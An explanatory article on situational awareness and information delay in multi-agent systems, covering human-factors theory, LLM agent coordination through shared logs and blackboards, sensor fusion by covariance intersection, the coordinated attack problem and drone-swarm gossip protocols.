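# Situational awareness and information delay in multi-agent AI systems

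## What situational awareness means for a group of agents

Situational awareness is knowledge of what is happening in one's surroundings, what it means for the task at hand and what is likely to happen next. The idea comes from military aviation, and researchers later applied it to air traffic control, firefighting, power stations and driving. People in these jobs make many decisions in quick succession as the situation changes, and how well they understand it limits how good those decisions can be.

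The same holds for machines. In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that observes, decides and acts by itself. In a multi-agent system, several agents, such as drones searching a valley or programs writing software, work together on one task. No agent observes everything, and what one finds out may reach the others late or not at all. The group can therefore fail even if every agent acts sensibly on the information it has.

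### Three levels of awareness

The most widely used definition comes from Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, Endsley (1994) divided awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Comprehension depends on perception, and projection depends on both.

Perception means taking in the state of the things that matter, such as an aircraft's height and speed. Perception failed aboard an L-1011 airliner over Florida in 1972. The whole crew was concentrating on a problem with the nose gear indicator, and nobody noticed that the aircraft was descending. It crashed in the Everglades, killing 99 people by Endsley's count. People whose attention narrows like this usually feel sure that they are watching the most important thing, but Endsley points out that they cannot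 know whether they are right without checking what they have stopped watching.

Comprehension is working out what separate facts mean for the agent's goals. Pew (1994), in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who took off without setting the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. They had just received an alert for windshear, a sudden change in the wind. When the aircraft began to behave badly, the crew noticed the symptoms but mistook them for windshear and responded to that, and the aircraft crashed. Pew thinks that with proper handling the aircraft could have become airborne even with its flaps in the wrong position.

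Projection means predicting how the situation will develop in the near future. An air traffic controller does this when judging whether two flight paths will cross. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's list of typical errors, which includes "over-projection of current trends". A controller would make this error by assuming that a descending airliner will keep descending at the same rate when the pilot is about to level off. The controller knows where the aircraft is and understands what it is doing, but is wrong about where it will be a minute later.

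Endsley distinguishes situational awareness from the decisions based on it. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a commercial airliner, the crew's rule was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. In Endsley's view, the crew's error was believing that the aircraft was hostile, and the decision to fire followed from that belief. Good awareness does not guarantee good performance, since an agent may not know the right action or may not have time to carry it out. In a 1990 experiment by Endsley, people with poor awareness did not necessarily perform poorly if they realised they lacked it and could adjust what they did.

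All of this concerns people, and Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, even hold that situational awareness exists only in the human mind. For a machine, the three levels are best read as functions that imply nothing about consciousness. For example, a drone's camera detects a tree lying across a road, and its software determines that an ambulance cannot pass, then estimates that traffic will soon back up to the bridge.

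### From one mind to a group

Individual awareness is what a single agent perceives, understands and expects. Its quality depends on the agent's duties, because only facts relevant to those duties count.

Agents have shared awareness when they have the same understanding of the things they all need to know. They do not need identical knowledge, because each agent's job also involves facts the others do not need.

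Agents have distributed awareness when their understandings of the situation differ but fit together well enough for the joint task. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues base their theory of awareness on the interactions between human and non-human agents, so they study the whole system rather than the individual mind.

Researchers disagree about which of these last two states a group should aim for, but neither side wants every agent to know everything. Endsley and Jones give the example of the crew of an F-15E strike aircraft, a pilot and a weapons officer. Both need to know where the target is, because an officer with a different position in mind may release the weapons at the wrong time. Both also need to know the state of the weapons, because a pilot who does not know they have been released may fail to turn away from the explosions.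 But much of what each of them watches does not concern the other, and passing it all on would make the useful reports harder to notice.

Endsley and Jones distinguish several possible states for two agents who need the same fact. Both may be right, one may be right and the other wrong, or they may be wrong in different ways. Whenever their beliefs differ, comparing them will show that there is an error. Endsley and Jones consider it most dangerous when both agents hold the same wrong belief. In a flight crew, nothing in the conversation then points to a problem, and it may take an outside event to reveal it, such as a warning of a mountain that the crew did not expect on the flight path. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, particularly if they all rely on one source.

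### Partial, delayed and inconsistent information

Endsley and Jones also listed ways to damage an enemy's awareness, including withholding information, delaying it and supplying conflicting information. All three problems can occur in a group of cooperating agents without any enemy, and people often call them all "poor communication". An invented example shows how they differ.

After a storm, three drones search the north, middle and south of a valley for a road that an ambulance can use. The drones, called North, Middle and South after the areas they cover, all carry a map made at 9:50 that shows the valley road as open. At 9:55 a tree falls across it. North flies over the spot at 10:00 and records the tree. Its message reaches Middle at 10:01, but South is behind a ridge and receives nothing until 10:06.

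An agent has partial information when it can observe only some of the facts that matter. Middle and South cannot see the road from where they are, and no drone has yet looked at the bridge further south. With a perfect radio, North could share its discovery at once, but no drone would have information about the bridge to share.

Information delay is the time between a change in the world and the moment an agent can act on it. For the fallen tree, the delay is five minutes for North, six for Middle and eleven for South. Until 10:06, South's entry for the road is stale, meaning it was correct when the drone obtained it but no longer is. Engineers also use the term "age of information" for the time since an agent's newest report was true at its source. At 10:05, the age of South's information about the road is fifteen minutes.

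Two agents have inconsistent views when their beliefs about the same fact cannot both be true. Between 10:00 and 10:06, the road is impassable on North's map and open on South's. If both drones advise the ambulance at 10:03, the driver gets opposite instructions.

Delay and inconsistency are easy to confuse because the delay caused the inconsistency in this story, but each can occur without the other. From 9:55 to 10:00 all three maps agreed but were wrong, so an engineer who checked only whether the drones agreed would have found nothing to repair. Two drones could also photograph the tree at the same instant and disagree because the software on one of them classified it as a shadow, and a faster radio would not resolve that disagreement.

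Each defect needs a different remedy. Another camera or drone makes information less partial, a faster link reduces delay, and agents with inconsistent views need a rule for deciding which report to believe. A remedy for one defect can also cause another. North told the others something they could not see, but its message reached them at different times, so Middle and South had contradictory maps for five minutes. Endsley and Jones note that conflicting information in turn creates uncertainty and delay for whoever has to find out which report is correct.

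### Language models as agents

Many recent multi-agent systems consist of LLM agents, which use a large language model (LLM) to choose their actions. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. At each step, the model receives a text with its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. It writes some reasoning and then a request for an action, such as opening a file, running a test or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the request in a step called a tool call and adds the result to the text. The cycle then repeats.

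The context window is the text, up to a maximum length, that the model can use when it writes its next output. It contains all the information an LLM agent has apart from the model's general knowledge from training, so it is the closest thing the agent has to a picture of the situation.

Shared state is anything that more than one agent can read or change, such as files, a common memory, messages or the physical surroundings. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on LLM agents that work at the same time, distinguishes local from shared state by who can change it. An agent's context window is local because only that agent can alter it directly. Its mailbox is part of the shared environment because other agents write to it.

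When an agent reads a file, a copy of the contents goes into its context window. If another agent then edits the file, the copy stays the same. The first agent won't know about the edit unless it reads the file again or someone tells it.

Some systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. An orchestrator often knows only what the other agents report about their work. Its information can therefore be incomplete, out of date or contradictory, like any other agent's, and its mistakes affect every agent it directs.

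### Where delay comes from

Four sources of delay add up between an event and an agent's response to it.

The sensing interval is the time between looks. A drone that passes over a road every ten minutes will find a fallen tree, on average, five minutes after it falls, and ten minutes after at worst, however good its camera is. People with too many instruments to watch at once also check them in turn, and Endsley observes that the resulting error depends on how much each value changes between checks. An agent can therefore check slow-changing facts rarely.

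Transmission is the time a report spends on its way. It includes relays, repeated attempts and any period out of range, such as the minutes South spent behind the ridge.

A report that has arrived may still have to wait while the agent processes earlier ones, which is called queueing delay. Suppose that messages reach an agent every ten seconds and each takes twelve seconds to process. Each message then waits two seconds longer than the one before, so the hundredth waits over three minutes, even though the link has not slowed. Volumes can be very large. According to Endsley and Jones, the American command centre in the 1991 Gulf War was equipped for more than 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day, or about eight calls and nearly two messages every second. Sending more reports to improve awareness can therefore delay each of them.

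The inference window, which is particular to LLM agents, is the time a model spends producing its next action, during which the world may change. Yang and colleagues put it at seconds to minutes, while a tool call finishes in milliseconds. If an agent thinks for thirty seconds before a file write that takes thirty milliseconds, other agents may alter the shared state several times before it finishes thinking.

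Suppose an LLM agent directs the ambulance using South's map. It reads the map at 10:05:30 and takes forty seconds to choose a route. North's report reaches South at 10:06, and at 10:06:10 the agent sends the ambulance down the valley road. By then the map had been correct for ten seconds. A faster radio between South and the agent would not have helped, because the map was corrected after the agent read it and before the agent acted.

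Unequal delays also change the order in which reports arrive. Endsley and Jones cite a study by Adelman and colleagues, which found that Patriot air defence officers' decisions to engage differed by as much as five-fold depending on the order in which they received the information. The study tested people, and its result would need further tests before being applied to machines. It does suggest that average delay does not fully measure the problem, since two agents may receive the same reports with the same average delay and reach different conclusions.

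### Five views of the problem

Researchers and engineers have proposed five broad ways of keeping a group's awareness coherent, and they differ over which defect matters most.

- Advocates of a common operating picture, a single maintained display or data store from which every agent reads, regard inconsistent information as the central defect.
- Others hold that agents with different jobs should have different but compatible pictures, and for them the trouble is partial information, in the sense that an agent lacks a fact its own job requires.
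- A third group, with a background in databases, concentrates on delay, because an agent that acts on a stale copy can spoil the work of others, and proposes to control how agents read and change shared state.
- Designers of agents that predict what they have not been told start from partial information, which they expect to persist however good the communications are, and have each agent estimate what it cannot observe.
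- The remaining view is that decisions belong in one place, because several agents deciding separately will act on inconsistent views and make choices that do not fit together.

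## The case for one picture shared by every agent

Two agents can contradict each other about a fact only if each has its own version of it. Advocates of a common operating picture therefore want the group to share a single version that every agent helps update. If the three drones in the valley had worked from one map, no two could have given the ambulance driver opposite instructions at 10:03. South, behind its ridge, could not have read the map, but it would have detected this and could have told the driver.

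A single picture also makes mistakes easier to fix. An agent that corrects a shared entry corrects it for the whole group, whereas if each agent kept its own copy, someone would have to find and change every copy of the wrong entry. The agents may still all hold the same wrong belief until someone corrects the entry.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the strongest formal support for one shared picture. They rank the states of knowledge that a group of computers can be in. At the lowest level, someone who had all the computers' information could work out a fact, even if no single computer knows it. Higher up, every computer knows the fact, and higher still, every computer knows that every computer knows it. The fact is common knowledge if this series continues without end. These levels differ in a network, but they coincide when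 the computers share one memory and everything they know comes from its contents, because they can all read the same contents and they all know this.

### From command posts to blackboards

The term "common operating picture" comes from the armed forces. It refers to a display of where friendly and enemy forces are and what they are doing, shown in the same form at several headquarters so that officers in different places can plan from the same facts. Endsley and Jones list shared displays, conversation and common surroundings among the ways a team comes to share awareness. Stanton and colleagues object that people in different jobs will need to see even the shared facts differently.

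Computer scientists developed a similar arrangement called a blackboard system, in which programs with different specialities read and add to a common data store without needing to send each other messages. An early example was Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech that Lee Erman and colleagues described in 1980. *ARIADNE* (2026), a paper on agents that write code for programming contests, distinguishes a blackboard from plain shared memory because the blackboard accumulates hypotheses and partial results for every agent to build on. Robot designers have used blackboards to connect programs for vision, planning and movement through one shared model of the world.

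Han and Zhang adapted the blackboard design to LLM agents in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025). Their agents communicate only through the board. A language model selects which agents act next, and each selected agent reads the entire board and writes its output back to it. Agents selected in the same round therefore start from the same text.

Agents with identical facts can still choose incompatible actions. Two drones with the same map may both fly to the same uninspected bridge. Designers address this by adding the agents' intentions to the shared picture. In *Concept-Guided Exploration* (2026), software agents explore a building and record its rooms and walls in a shared graph, a network of linked entries. An agent that plans to explore a room adds that plan to the graph, and a monitoring agent settles conflicts between these plans. The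 graph also sets the order of work, since the agent that looks for doors stays inactive until the graph contains a confirmed room.

### A shared log and a shared task list

A task list serves the same purpose for programming agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system that combines such a list with a log of findings and has no orchestrator.

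Every DeLM agent receives the whole assignment and has its own working copy of the files. The first agent to start reserves part of the work for itself and lists other parts for its peers to claim. Each item goes to the first agent that claims it, and an agent can hold only one unfinished item at a time. All agents can see which agent has claimed each item and whether that agent is still running.

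As soon as an agent has a result that another could use, it adds a short entry to the log. A FACT entry records a finding with the evidence for it, and a FAIL entry records an approach that did not work. Agents can attach files, which others may inspect or copy into their own work. Nobody can edit an old entry, so an agent that finds a defect adds a FAIL entry describing when it occurs. The correction follows as a new entry or a new task.

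Agents read the log when they start, before they begin a new line of work, before they combine their parts and before they submit. Each time they receive only what is new, so the full state doesn't have to be sent to everyone after every change. Each agent submits its own complete solution, but must first deal with any reported failure that affects that solution.

In one run, four agents were designing an optical device, and two of them independently began to adjust the same five measurements. Before either had finished, one saw in the log that the other had claimed this work, so it stopped its own search and returned to a different part of the design.

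Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of problems that agents solve through a computer's command line. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, two DeLM agents reached 93% accuracy and averaged 65 minutes per task. A single agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents, reached 82% and averaged 131 minutes. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose from 72% to 85% and the time fell from 27 minutes to 17. The speed gains are more certain than the accuracy gains, because each figure averages only three runs and GPT-6 Astra's accuracy varied between runs by about as much as it improved. Mao and colleagues also chose long tasks on purpose, because a single agent often finishes a short one before coordination can help.

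Mao and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Two agents that could not see what the other was doing took longer than one agent working alone. Two agents that had no log but could send each other any direct message they wanted were only 3 to 9% faster than one. The researchers explain that messages do not build up into a lasting record that agents can revisit and correct. This comparison is good evidence for the shared picture because it separates the value of a common record from the value of communication.

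Four agents finished the work even faster than two, but accuracy was three to four points lower. Each agent built less of its own solution and took more from the others, so a defect in one shared part could reach several solutions. With GPT-6 Astra, reading the log also rose from 9% of the total cost for two agents to 18% for four, while with Claude Opus 5.5 it stayed below 4%.

### Merging what several robots see

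Robots must first combine what their cameras show into one model. Zhang's MIT thesis, *Contextual Knowledge Sharing in Multi-Agent Long-Horizon Planning Settings* (2025), presents a software module that combines the robots' partial views into one world state, which includes the positions of objects and robots. The module gives this state to a planner that chooses actions for the whole team. The planner comes from *LLaMAR* (2024) and uses a language model to plan, act, correct failed actions and verify what the robots have completed.

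Zhang reports that the planner's success rate improved by over 16% when it received a perfect world state from an oracle, a source that is always right. This result is best read as an estimate of how much an accurate picture helps this planner. A picture merged from the robots' own views could contain errors and gaps, and would probably help less.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of sharing what agents already know. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own language model, did household tasks together. Each had a private record of where objects were. In one condition, the software synchronised the two records whenever the agents were in the same room, without errors or delay. Over 1,000 tasks and four language models, this reduced the number of simulation steps needed by up to 25%, but hardly changed how often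 the agents succeeded. One likely reason is that sharing never provided a fact that both agents lacked, but spared them a search they could have completed anyway.

The weakest of the four models did worst of all when it had synchronised records but could not see what its partner was doing. The records did not show who had made each entry, so an agent could learn that a cup had moved without learning that its partner had moved it. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the model could not infer that its partner was responsible.

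When two records disagree, the simplest rule is to keep the newer one. That was safe in this experiment because only the two agents could move objects, and each recorded whatever it did. It would be risky in the valley. If North correctly reports a fallen tree and Middle's software later classifies the same tree as a shadow, the newer report is wrong. Changing one entry may also make others wrong. The planner for teams of different robots described in *KGLAMP* (2026) therefore carries each change in its shared graph through to related entries. For example, marking a road as blocked should also change every route that uses it.

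### Counting the same report twice

For measurements, engineers usually combine all the reports and give the more accurate ones more weight. Suppose that North estimates how far along the road the tree lies. The variance of an estimate is the average of its squared error, so a variance of 1 square metre means that the estimate is typically about a metre out. Middle makes its own estimate with the same variance. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel when an agent averages the two. The usual rule adds the inverses of the variances:

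1/P = 1/1 + 1/1 = 2, so P = 0.5

Suppose Middle never saw the tree and only passed on North's estimate. The average of a number and its copy is the same number, so the true variance is still 1, but an agent that assumes the reports are independent calculates 0.5. More generally, if two estimates of variance 1 have errors with correlation c, the variance of their average is (1 + c)/2, which is 0.5 for independent estimates (c = 0) and 1 for copies (c = 1).

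False confidence makes later corrections less effective. Suppose North's estimate of the tree's position is 3 metres out, has a variance of 1, and reaches an agent ten times by different routes. If the agent treats the ten copies as independent, it calculates a variance of 0.1. South then measures the position with a variance of 1 and happens to get it exactly right. South's measurement should get half the weight and move the merged position 1.5 metres towards the truth, but it gets one-eleventh of the weight and moves the position only 27 centimetres.

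Copied information can be harder to spot than a forwarded message. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists other reasons why robots' errors may be related: the robots may have started from the same earlier estimate, observed the same scene or used the same model of how objects move. Recording where each report came from helps, but an agent may receive only a merged estimate that it cannot separate into its sources.

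Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method in 1997 that works without such a record. It is called covariance intersection, and *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) describes it as the most popular method for this problem. To merge estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, an agent chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates:

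P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

The usual rule gives both reports full weight, but here the two weights add up to one, so two equally good reports count as much as one. If both variances are 1, the first line becomes 1/P = ω + (1 − ω) = 1 for any ω. With equal weights, the results compare as follows.

| Middle's report | True variance of the average | Usual rule reports | Covariance intersection reports |
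|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of North's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A copy of North's | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Covariance intersection avoids the false confidence in the second row but is too cautious in the first, where the reports are independent. There, it produces the same merged position as the usual rule, but the agent claims only half the precision it has.

The method is more useful when agents are good at different things. Suppose that North locates the tree with a variance of 1 from north to south and 4 from east to west, and that Middle's variances are the reverse. In two dimensions P becomes a matrix, a table that holds the variance in each direction, and the same formulas apply. Equal weights give a variance of 1.6 in both directions, which is much better than each drone's 4 in its weak direction but worse than the 1 in its strong direction. If the reports were known to be independent, the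 combined variance would be 0.8 in both directions. Engineers choose ω to make the overall uncertainty as small as possible. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests the sum of the variances as one measure of this uncertainty. In this example, the sum falls from 5 to 3.2.

*State Estimation* (2026) says the guarantee holds for every choice of ω, but criticises the method as pessimistic because it treats all data as completely correlated. The guarantee also depends on each agent being right about its own accuracy, so it offers no protection against a drone that mistakes a tree for a shadow and reports high confidence. It applies only to numerical estimates. An LLM agent that reads the same claim in three log entries has no variance to adjust, so it has to find out whether three agents checked the claim or two of them repeated the third.

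### What messages cannot establish

Agents without a shared memory have to build their common picture from messages. Halpern and Moses proved a limit on what such messages can achieve, and they begin with a puzzle that shows why the limit matters.

A shared display gives a group more than identical private copies would when everyone can see that the others are looking at it too. Suppose two children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that she is muddy, and nobody ever can. But if he first announces to the whole group that at least one child is muddy, both muddy children answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, even though they already knew what he announced. Each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered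 "yes" at once. The announcement would be useless if he whispered it to each child separately.

The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, is about whether messages can replace such a display. Two generals are on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a proposal to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A does not know this, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so B will not attack unless A acknowledges it in turn.

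No number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose some plan worked, and consider the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, and so must attack either way. Since the generals attack only together, the other must also attack even if the last message is lost. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. That leaves only a plan with no messages, and without messages B never learns of the attack.

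Halpern and Moses showed that the generals could attack safely only if the attack were common knowledge. They also proved, more generally, that if any message may be lost, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it.

Reliable delivery does not remove the difficulty if the delay is uncertain. Halpern and Moses imagine two computers, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either immediately or after ε seconds. When R2 sends a message without a time on it, R2 has to wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has it. D2 does not know when R2 started waiting, so each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, and the series never ends. If messages always took exactly ε seconds, however long that was, the fact that R2 had sent one would become common knowledge once that time had passed. The same would happen if both computers read one perfect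 clock and R2 wrote the time on its message.

A shared log has this limit too if agents work from copies of it. Between readings, a DeLM agent relies on what is already in its context window, and other agents cannot be certain it has seen a new entry.

In practice, computers coordinate all the time. Halpern's later essay *A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the generals' difficulty to a task that requires common knowledge, which they cannot attain. Most tasks do not require it. Halpern and Moses define a weaker state, ε-common knowledge, in which all agents learn a fact within ε seconds of each other and know that they do. A broadcast produces this state if it is certain to reach all agents within ε seconds of each other. ε-common knowledge is enough for any task in which agents may act up to ε seconds apart. Distributed databases work similarly, since their sites usually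 record a transaction at slightly different times and disagree only for that short interval.

The generals can also accept a small risk. Suppose A decides to attack whatever happens and sends three messengers by separate routes, each with a one-in-ten chance of capture. If B attacks on receiving any message, the chance that A attacks alone is only one in a thousand.

How much agreement the drones need also depends on their task. If a broadcast is certain to reach all three within a minute of reaching the first, no drone will rely on the old map for more than a minute after another has the new one. That is good enough for an ambulance ten minutes away, but useless for two drones carrying a stretcher that they must release at the same instant. While South is behind the ridge, even the one-minute limit can't be guaranteed, because nobody can say when its message will arrive.

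## The case for different but compatible pictures

Keeping one picture identical across several agents is hard when messages arrive late or may be lost. Stanton and colleagues argue that the agents often do not need one. Their 2006 theory of distributed awareness treats awareness as a property of the whole system, in which each member needs only the knowledge its own task requires and the same fact can properly mean different things to different members.

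### One gas reading with three meanings

Stanton and colleagues illustrate the theory with a fire crew. A handheld analyser measures the toxic gas in a building and compares the level with a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display and decides to get out. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is in danger and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

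The gas gives the firefighter a reason to leave and the commander a reason to change the whole crew's plan. The commander acts correctly without seeing the gas reading, and nobody has to explain their reasoning. This works only if the commander knows what a firefighter's pause in a doorway means, and Stanton and colleagues accept that such customs may cause problems for newcomers.

The theory draws on distributed cognition, the work of the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how crews and their instruments solve problems together. In one of his examples, airline pilots preparing to land set small markers around the airspeed dial at the speeds they will need, and then only have to compare the needle with the markers. A researcher who tested each pilot's memory would miss how the cockpit as a whole keeps track of the speeds. Stanton and colleagues make the same argument about awareness.

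When members of a group know different things, they need a way to find what others know. In what psychologists call transactive memory, each member remembers some things and knows whom to ask about the rest. Stanton and colleagues call the equivalent for situational awareness "meta-SA", meaning knowledge of what other agents know. They consider the links between agents more important than what any one agent knows, because an agent that knows which link to use can get a missing fact when it needs it.

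The researchers applied the theory to simulated attacks in a training control room for the Royal Navy's Type 23 frigates. An observer sat behind an officer and listened to the radio traffic through the console. The researchers also interviewed an expert about the decisions involved. From the interviews they extracted 64 things the crew had to know about, such as targets, radar and weapons, and linked them in a network. Twelve of these had five or more links to others. Planning drew on seven of the twelve, identifying targets on five and engaging them on ten. Intelligence mattered only during planning.

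The crew's information needs clearly changed with the task, but the study is weak evidence against a shared picture. The frigate had a shared picture on the displays of the two officers who directed the defence, and most information passed through them. The researchers mapped who needed what information but did not test whether crews that shared less performed better. They do suggest that extra sharing could do harm by bringing in irrelevant facts, delaying action on information that has already arrived and giving some links too much weight.

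### The dispute with Endsley

*Is situation awareness all in the mind?* describes where different disciplines locate awareness. Psychologists place it in individual minds, so a team's awareness is the sum of its members'. Engineers place it in displays and other objects, while researchers who study whole systems place it in the interaction between people and objects.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argued that the critics' objections rest on misreadings of the three-level model. Some critics were not persuaded and pointed out that the model's diagram reduces the environment to a single arrow leading into a box for the person's awareness.

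Part of this dispute is over the definition of situational awareness, which no experiment can settle. Endsley and Jones reserve the term for human minds, so for them a gas analyser has no situational awareness. Stanton and colleagues say the analyser is aware, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what a team should share. Endsley and Jones already limited shared awareness to facts that several members need, and Stanton and colleagues accept that members' awareness may overlap for short periods. *State-of-Science*, a later review from Stanton's group, recommends choosing the model of awareness that suits the problem.

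The two views still differ on shared facts, meaning those that several members need. Endsley and Jones want those members to understand a shared fact in the same way, whereas Stanton and colleagues want each member to understand it in the way its own job requires. An experiment could test these views against each other. Researchers would give every team the same facts and the same list of who knows what, and have half the teams agree on what each shared fact means before acting. All teams would have enough time that the discussion would not cut into the task. The researchers would then stop the task at intervals and question each member separately.

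If teams whose members gave more similar answers performed better, even when every member already knew enough for their own job, that would support Endsley's view, whereas finding that similarity made no difference would support Stanton's. If two teams' members answered equally well but one team did better because its members knew whom to ask, that would count against treating a team's awareness as the simple sum of its members' awareness.

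### Selective gossip in a drone swarm

Engineers who adopt this view need a rule for what each machine passes on and to whom. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) presents one for drones that each carry a small language model and have no orchestrator. A small model can miss an important instruction in a long text full of old messages, so the design limits what each drone keeps and sends.

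After each tool call, software turns the result into a note containing the finding, a short summary, keywords, the time, the drone that made it and a category tag. Each drone's memory has a fixed core area for the mission and standing instructions. It also has one queue for the drone's own notes and a separate queue for the notes received from each other drone. When a queue is full, the software deletes its oldest notes. The model reads the core area and all the queues before each decision.

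Gossip is a way of spreading information in which each agent tells its neighbours, who may then tell theirs. Here, ordinary software decides what to tell each drone within radio range:

1. It checks that the note's category is on a list fixed before the mission, and that the neighbour is not already known to have the note.
2. It looks up notes with the same tag that came from that neighbour, as an estimate of what the neighbour knows.
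3. It compares the new note with each of these and gives their similarity in meaning a score, s, from 0 to 1.
4. It gives each old note a weight, w = 1 − age/900, with the age in seconds. Notes older than 15 minutes have no weight.
5. It calculates 1 − s × w for each old note and takes the lowest result as the new note's novelty. If there are no old notes to compare, the novelty is 1.
6. It sends nothing if the novelty is below 0.15 and the whole note if it is 0.66 or more. In between, the language model writes a shorter version to send.

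Suppose North has a new note about the fallen tree, and Middle once sent North a note with a similarity of 0.9. North's action depends on how old Middle's note is.

| Age of Middle's note | Novelty of North's note | North sends |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.13 | Nothing |
| 90 seconds | 0.19 | A shortened note |
| 10 minutes | 0.70 | The whole note |

This is a simple form of transactive memory, since each drone keeps a record of what the others seem to know. The score measures whether a note would be new to a neighbour, but a new note may still be useless to it. Only the list of categories accounts for what the neighbour needs. Judging novelty by similarity might also lead the software to suppress a correction as a repetition, since "the road is open" and "the road is closed" share most of their words. Iannoli and colleagues reduce the effect of common wording by subtracting the average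 for each category before comparing notes, but they did not test contradictory notes.

In their simulated mission, ten drones searched adjacent strips of ground for 5, 10 or 20 people who were walking or running. Someone who crossed into another strip could be seen twice, so the drones had to work out from descriptions whether they had already counted that person. A run was complete only if every drone finished its search, landed and disarmed.

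The selective system completed all 60 runs. When drones sent every event to all their neighbours (flooding), they completed 70 to 85% of runs, depending on the number of survivors. Most of the failed runs reached the final phase, but some drones did not land or disarm. A third version, which let the language model decide whether to forward each event to each neighbour, never completed a run. The drones in that version made an average of 1,078 forwarding decisions per run and got stuck before the search began.

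The selective system used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as flooding. It also sent less than 0.5 megabytes per mission, compared with 6 to 7 for flooding, and counted survivors slightly more accurately. A conventional program without cooperation also completed every run, but it counted many people more than once.

The drones that used flooding also lacked the organised memory, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from gossip. Iannoli and colleagues also did not compare their system with a common operating picture. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested read only new log entries, which uses far fewer resources than flooding. Counting survivors also required some shared awareness, because each drone needed to know whom the others had already counted.

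### One local rule and no names

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses no record of which agent has which information. Each agent runs a copy of the same small language model and receives messages through randomly labelled channels. It has no information about which agent is at the other end or how many agents there are. Its input includes its task, its own evidence, its remaining budget and its current commitment (a claim it treats as settled, such as a target's location). In a single step, the model chooses an action, decides whether to send a message and may change its commitment.

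A message, called a trace, has a limited lifetime and carries a claim with scores for how new it is, how much evidence supports it and how much contradicts it. An agent that relays a trace cannot raise its scores and must shorten its lifetime, so a claim disappears unless agents find fresh evidence for it. An agent can drop a commitment if there is verified evidence against it.

Zou and colleagues trained the model to imitate decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also saw only one agent's view at a time. They also trained it to make the same decisions when the labels changed and to predict how its local view would develop.

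One test of Waggle, Silo-Bench, splits the data for a problem among the agents. With 64 agents, Waggle solved 58.2% of the problems, against 43.7% for the next best method and 15.0% for a hand-written local rule. On the hardest problems, its success rate fell from 76.6% with 16 agents to 17.1% with 64. Local views that fit together in a small group may therefore not be enough in a large one.

Another test introduced evidence against a claim that the agents had accepted, for instance by moving a target they were chasing. A group counted as recovered if the evidence led it to drop the old commitment and form a new one that the evidence supported. The test covered 40 settings, each with 32 or 64 agents working on one of two tasks.

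Zou and colleagues measure how long outdated information persists by tracking the total strength of the traces that still support the old claim. They plot this strength over time and take the area under the curve. Suppose the strength is 10 when the contrary evidence arrives, then 6, 2 and 0 in the following rounds. Adding these values gives an area of about 18. If the strength instead stays at 10 for two more rounds and then drops to 0, the area is about 30, even though the old traces disappear after three rounds in both cases. The measure reflects both how much outdated information remains and how long it lasts. It covers only traces, and an agent may still hold a wrong commitment after they have gone.

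The researchers then disrupted communication without retraining the model. The table shows quality and outdated traces relative to undisturbed operation.

| Disturbance | Task quality | Recovered, out of 40 | Outdated traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 36 | 1.00 |
| Messages up to one round late | 0.986 | 35 | 1.07 |
| Messages up to two rounds late | 0.969 | 34 | 1.15 |
| 10% of messages lost | 0.951 | 33 | 1.20 |
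| 20% of messages lost | 0.905 | 30 | 1.34 |
| 10% of agents suspended for two rounds | 0.925 | 32 | 1.27 |
| Up to two rounds late and 10% lost | 0.895 | 31 | 1.33 |

Three fewer recoveries out of 40 could be chance, but every measure worsened as more messages were lost. Groups that recovered took 4.5 rounds to form a new commitment without disturbance, 5.8 with 10% loss and 6.7 with 20%. Performance therefore declined gradually under these short disturbances. Zou and colleagues did not test permanent loss of information or agents that lie.

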